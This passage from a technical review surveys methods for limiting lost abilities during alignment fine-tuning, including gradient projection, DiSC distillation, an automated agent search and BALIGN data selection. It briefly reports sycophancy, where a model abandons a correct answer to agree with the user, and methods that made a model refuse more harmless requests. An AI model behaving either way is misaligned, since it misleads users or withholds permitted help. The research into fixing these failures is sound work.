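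Projection preserved nearly all of Qwen's instruction-following ability without weakening its safety on this test, though Qwen's MMLU score fell further than under ordinary training. In Llama, projection prevented about 60% of the loss in instruction following. Weight averaging prevented 78% of that loss but kept only 62% of the safety gain. This is consistent with the curvature argument, which implies that averaging removes a larger share of the damage than of the gain.

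LoRA preserved abilities worst, although it had protected reasoning well when Lee and colleagues trained models on refusals the models had generated themselves. Training fewer weights therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss of ability. Adding 10,000 general preference examples (a form of replay) made safety training much less effective and still left both models worse at following instructions than before.

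Sun and colleagues also report an average gain over ten tests, which projection raised from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama. This average overstates the general benefit. It averages the percentage changes from each test's starting score, so SimpleQA, where the models started at about 2% and 3%, has a very large influence. SimpleQA accounts for about 86% of Qwen's improvement over ordinary training and more than all of Llama's. Without SimpleQA, ordinary training would have had the higher average for Llama. The individual scores are better evidence, and they still show a benefit for instruction following.

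In a timed SFT run, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, while ordinary training took 1 hour 49 minutes and training with added general data took just over 4 hours. Projection needs only 100 to 200 examples per ability, but the developer has to choose which abilities to preserve. Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.94% when the reference examples covered only helpfulness and 3.17% when they covered only truthfulness. Sun and colleagues tested only models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

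### Letting the model set its own targets

Ordinary fine-tuning on a document pushes the probability of each next word towards 100%, however many other words would have been reasonable. The method that Padmanabhan and colleagues propose, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), uses less extreme targets. A frozen copy of the model reads the earlier sentences of a document and then predicts the next sentence. The model in training predicts the same sentence without seeing the earlier ones, and learns by minimizing

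KL(copy with context || model without context)

Suppose an article says that a museum has moved to Lyon, and a later sentence mentions the city. The copy, which sees the article's opening, gives "Lyon" a probability of 60%, while the model, which doesn't, gives it 5%. DiSC raises the model's probability towards 60%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would raise it towards 100%. If the earlier sentences don't affect a prediction, the copy and the model agree on it at the start of training, so the loss produces no update.

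DiSC was tested on four chat models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly 15 points in instruction following, in addition to the 25 points in mathematics reported earlier. With DiSC, it lost fewer than 5 points on each and learned more from the documents than with ordinary fine-tuning. The other remedies did less well. Models trained with on-policy fine-tuning generally lost about as much ability as those trained with ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA often reduced the loss, but the models learned less.

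DiSC needs a second pass through a frozen copy of the model for each document. It takes less compute than an earlier version of context distillation because the copy doesn't have to write any text. However, these experiments taught new facts, not aligned behaviour. To use the idea for alignment, a developer can give the copy an instruction and train the model to behave the same way without the instruction. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2021 with a long prompt of exemplary conversations and models of up to 52 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues did it with an instruction to refuse. The SDPO results showed, though, that self-distillation isn't always safe.

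### An automated search for safety methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more evidence on using a frozen copy. In this work at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 agents searched for training methods to fix ten alignment failures in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. One failure was sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. The agents could not train the models on answers from a stronger model.

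For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues ran searches with different restrictions on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. They scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect safety score it closed:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| SFT on public data only | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| SFT on any permitted data, plus KL to a frozen copy | 18.7% |
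| Any training method | 26.4% |

The agents could use the KL term to set targets for the new behaviour or to keep the model near its starting point. The result suggests that staying close to a copy of the model can improve alignment training as well as preserve abilities, although each row comes from a single search.

Methods counted only if they passed a check of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, but the check allowed substantial losses. Among the methods reported for the ten failures, MMLU scores held steady or rose in eight and GSM8K scores in seven, though one method lost 10 points on GSM8K. IFEval scores fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. The check used only 200 IFEval prompts and could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these falls could be noise, but a fall in every case suggests a real loss of instruction-following ability. This loss appeared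 even though 63% of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed included a KL penalty or replay to protect abilities.

The same trade-off appeared in a separate search on a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, where the agents tried to improve ten safety measures at once. The four methods with the highest safety scores all failed the arithmetic check and made the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Choosing the preference pairs

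The sycophancy searches suggest that better data can't always make up for a limited training method. But with the method held fixed, the choice of data can still affect what a model loses. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, examined three features of the pairs used in DPO:

- **Reference margin.** This is the difference between the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer and that of the rejected one, under the reference model. A large positive value means that the model already favours the preferred answer. A large negative value means that training has to overturn a strong tendency.
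- **Length difference.** Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The gap that DPO tries to widen grows by 2, although the model hasn't learned to prefer better writing.
- **Similarity to general data.** This measures how much vocabulary a pair shares with examples of the abilities to be preserved.

DPO measures only improvement over the reference model, so it gives every preference pair the same weight at the start of training. Pairs the model already ranks correctly can therefore still cause drift.

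For each feature, Kim and colleagues sorted a public set of preference pairs by that feature, divided it into fifths, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth separately. Lost ability is the average drop in score, in points, across five tests. Preference gain is the increase, also in points, in the share of held-out pairs where the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

| Feature | Ability lost, lowest-risk fifth | Ability lost, highest-risk fifth | Preference gain, lowest-risk fifth | Preference gain, highest-risk fifth |
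|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference margin | 0.08 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Similarity | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.80 | 1.67 |

Pairs with extreme margins caused the most forgetting, and the model also learned less from them, so there is little reason to keep them. Similarity predicted how much the model learned but not how much it forgot. Kim and colleagues argue that margin and length affect forgetting by moving the weights further, but their main experiments measure lost ability, not how far the weights moved.

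Their method, BALIGN, combines the three features into one risk score and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. These are the results for Llama on pairs about harmlessness:

| Training pairs | Ability lost | Preference gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Training on a random 5% of the data preserved abilities almost as well as BALIGN, so nearly all the protection came from using less data. Careful selection mainly improved what the model learned. Selection mattered more for Qwen2.5-7B, where it reduced the loss of ability from 0.70 points with random pairs to 0.13.

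Selection takes little compute, at most one pass of the reference model over the data. BALIGN also had a better trade-off than the other selection methods at several values of β, so its benefit doesn't depend on one strength of regularization. But the researchers tuned its settings on held-out questions from the same five ability tests, so the results may be better than they would be on other abilities. Preference gain also doesn't measure whether the model's own answers improved.

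Filtering training data can also have side effects. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) found that rules for choosing SFT data changed how often models refused and how they wrote, most strongly when the rules kept little data. Two selections could make a model equally helpful but have very different effects on its refusals. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) studied pairs in which the preference conflicts with a separate score. Removing all of these pairs suppressed unwanted drift, but the models learned the preferences much less well, so the paper favours giving the pairs less weight instead.

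### Reducing, redirecting or undoing the change

These methods act at different points in training, and only some of them limit KL directly:

| Method | Effect on the change | Main price | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Holds predictions on old text in place | More data and computation | 175B (InstructGPT) |
| Weight averaging | Undoes part of it afterwards | Some of the alignment gain | 8B |
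| Gradient projection | Redirects each step | About 60% more training time | 8B |
| Context distillation | Sets targets by KL to a copy of the model | A second model pass | 52B (Anthropic, 2021) |
| Preference-data selection | Leaves out some updates | Possible side effects of filtering | 8B |

Gradient projection is the method least like a tighter KL limit. In the two-weight example, it shortened the step by only about a tenth but removed all the immediate damage to the reference loss. If large models behave the same way, two models could end up equally far from their reference but keep very different amounts of ability. Sun and colleagues don't report KL, so their results can't confirm this. Measuring KL for each row of their comparison would show how much of the benefit came from moving less and how much from moving in a better direction.

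Of the five methods, replay was tested on the largest model, where it still didn't preserve every score. Approximate replay, which uses public web text, has been tested only up to 14 billion parameters, and DiSC only up to 8 billion. Larger models lost less ability in some early experiments, so they may have less to gain from the other methods. A developer could also combine methods, for example by selecting data first and averaging the weights afterwards, but the benefits may overlap. The clearest test of a combination in these studies is replay with a KL penalty.
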